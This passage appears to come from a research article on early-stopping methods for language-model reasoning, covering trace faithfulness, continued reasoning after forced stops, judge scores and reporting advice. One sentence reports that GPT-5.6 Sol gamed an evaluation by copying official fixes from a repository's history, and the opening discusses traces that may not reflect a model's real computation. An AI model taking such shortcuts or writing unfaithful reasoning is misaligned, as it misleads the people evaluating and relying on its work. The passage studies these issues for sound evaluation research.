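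Even a trace that passes the checker may be unfaithful. The checker confirms that the trace is a legal run of A* and leads to the stated path, but the network might have found the path another way and written the search because its training text always contained one. To test this, an experimenter would have to alter a step in the trace, for instance by closing off the corridor it relies on, and see whether the path changes accordingly. The test would need mazes that the model cannot solve without a trace, since otherwise an unchanged path might again mean only that the maze was easy.

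### What remains after a forced stop

Nguyen and colleagues compared early-stopping methods and also measured how often models continued reasoning in the final answer and how well the retained text supported correct answers.

To detect continued reasoning, the researchers searched the final answers for markers that normally open or close the reasoning phase, and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". The rate of continued reasoning depended strongly on the model. Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning in nearly half of its answers after very early stops, and its rate rose again after late ones. Gemma 4 E4B's rate started at about 20% and fell almost to zero at later stops. R1-Qwen3-8B's rate peaked sharply at the earliest stops, while gpt-oss-20b almost never continued reasoning.

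A word search is a rough measure because "actually" can appear in an ordinary explanation, and a model can derive several new equations without using any of the listed words. Continued reasoning uses extra tokens, but it may also help the reader by supplying the missing steps.

To measure support for the answer, the evaluation used a DeepSeek model to score how well the retained reasoning justified the final answer, from 10 to 100. The model was also given the question and reference information. The table shows the average score for correct answers from gpt-oss-20b with full reasoning, and how far each stopping method fell below it.

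| Method | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full reasoning | 85.2 | 88.4 | 89.4 | 88.8 |
| DEER | −18.9 | −5.6 | −10.3 | −9.8 |
| EntroCut | −16.3 | −8.2 | −12.6 | −15.3 |
| DTSR-1 | −15.0 | −9.9 | −11.2 | −10.0 |
| TERMINATOR | −59.9 | −8.3 | −41.4 | −60.1 |

All of these answers were correct, so they would score the same on accuracy. TERMINATOR's low scores fit the earlier finding that it often stopped this model far too soon. Losses were smaller in some other cases. For example, DEER, EntroCut and DTSR-1 lost only 4 to 6 points with Qwen3.5-4B on GPQA Diamond.

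Each method's score comes from a sample of 100 of its correct answers, and the methods may have answered different questions correctly. Comparing only questions that both methods got right would remove this difference. The automated judge can also make mistakes, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that its score describes the visible text and doesn't show whether that text reflects the model's computation.

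Full reasoning also produced weak traces. Among its outputs that scored below 50, including both right and wrong answers, 36.1% lacked enough of a derivation and 49.0% had reasoning that contradicted the answer. For TERMINATOR, 71.7% of such outputs lacked enough of a derivation. Nguyen and colleagues infer that part of the problem comes from the models and would remain under a better stopping rule. These percentages cover only the weak outputs, so they do not measure how often each problem occurs overall.

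### Cheaper answers and better reasoning

A method that uses fewer tokens without losing accuracy saves computation, but this does not show that the model reasons better. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions without reasoning, and answers 80 correctly when it reasons for 1,000 tokens on every question. A controller then stops it after 100 tokens, but only on the 60 questions it can answer without reasoning. The model still answers 80 correctly and its average falls to 460 tokens per question, but its reasoning on the other 40 questions is exactly the same as before.

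The same is true of any prefix-preserving method, because it does not change the steps it keeps. The controller may raise accuracy by stopping the model before it abandons a correct answer or runs into a token limit, but stopping early does not improve the reasoning itself.

Methods that change the reasoning, through training or a different effort setting, could improve it, but higher accuracy alone would not show that they had. The model might have recalled more answers, guessed better or found a shortcut, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it copied official fixes from a repository's history. Better evidence would be more valid steps with the same number of tokens, on questions the model cannot answer directly. To show that those steps produced the answers, the experimenter would need to alter them and check that the answers change as they should.

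Experimenters should therefore report accuracy, total token use (including any reasoning after the stop), and the share of traces that are valid or sufficient. They should also add at least one test of faithfulness and report its results separately for questions the model can and cannot answer without reasoning. A program should check the steps where possible. Where an automated judge scores them instead, people should review a sample of its scores.

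An evaluation also needs to count correctness and support together for each question. If 80% of answers are correct and 70% of traces are sufficient, the share with both could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Suppose full reasoning gives 80 correct answers out of 100, 72 of them with sufficient text. A stopping rule uses half the tokens and gives 79 correct answers, 50 of them with sufficient text. Someone who needs only the answers loses one correct answer under the stopping rule, while someone who has to check the work before using it loses 22 usable answers.
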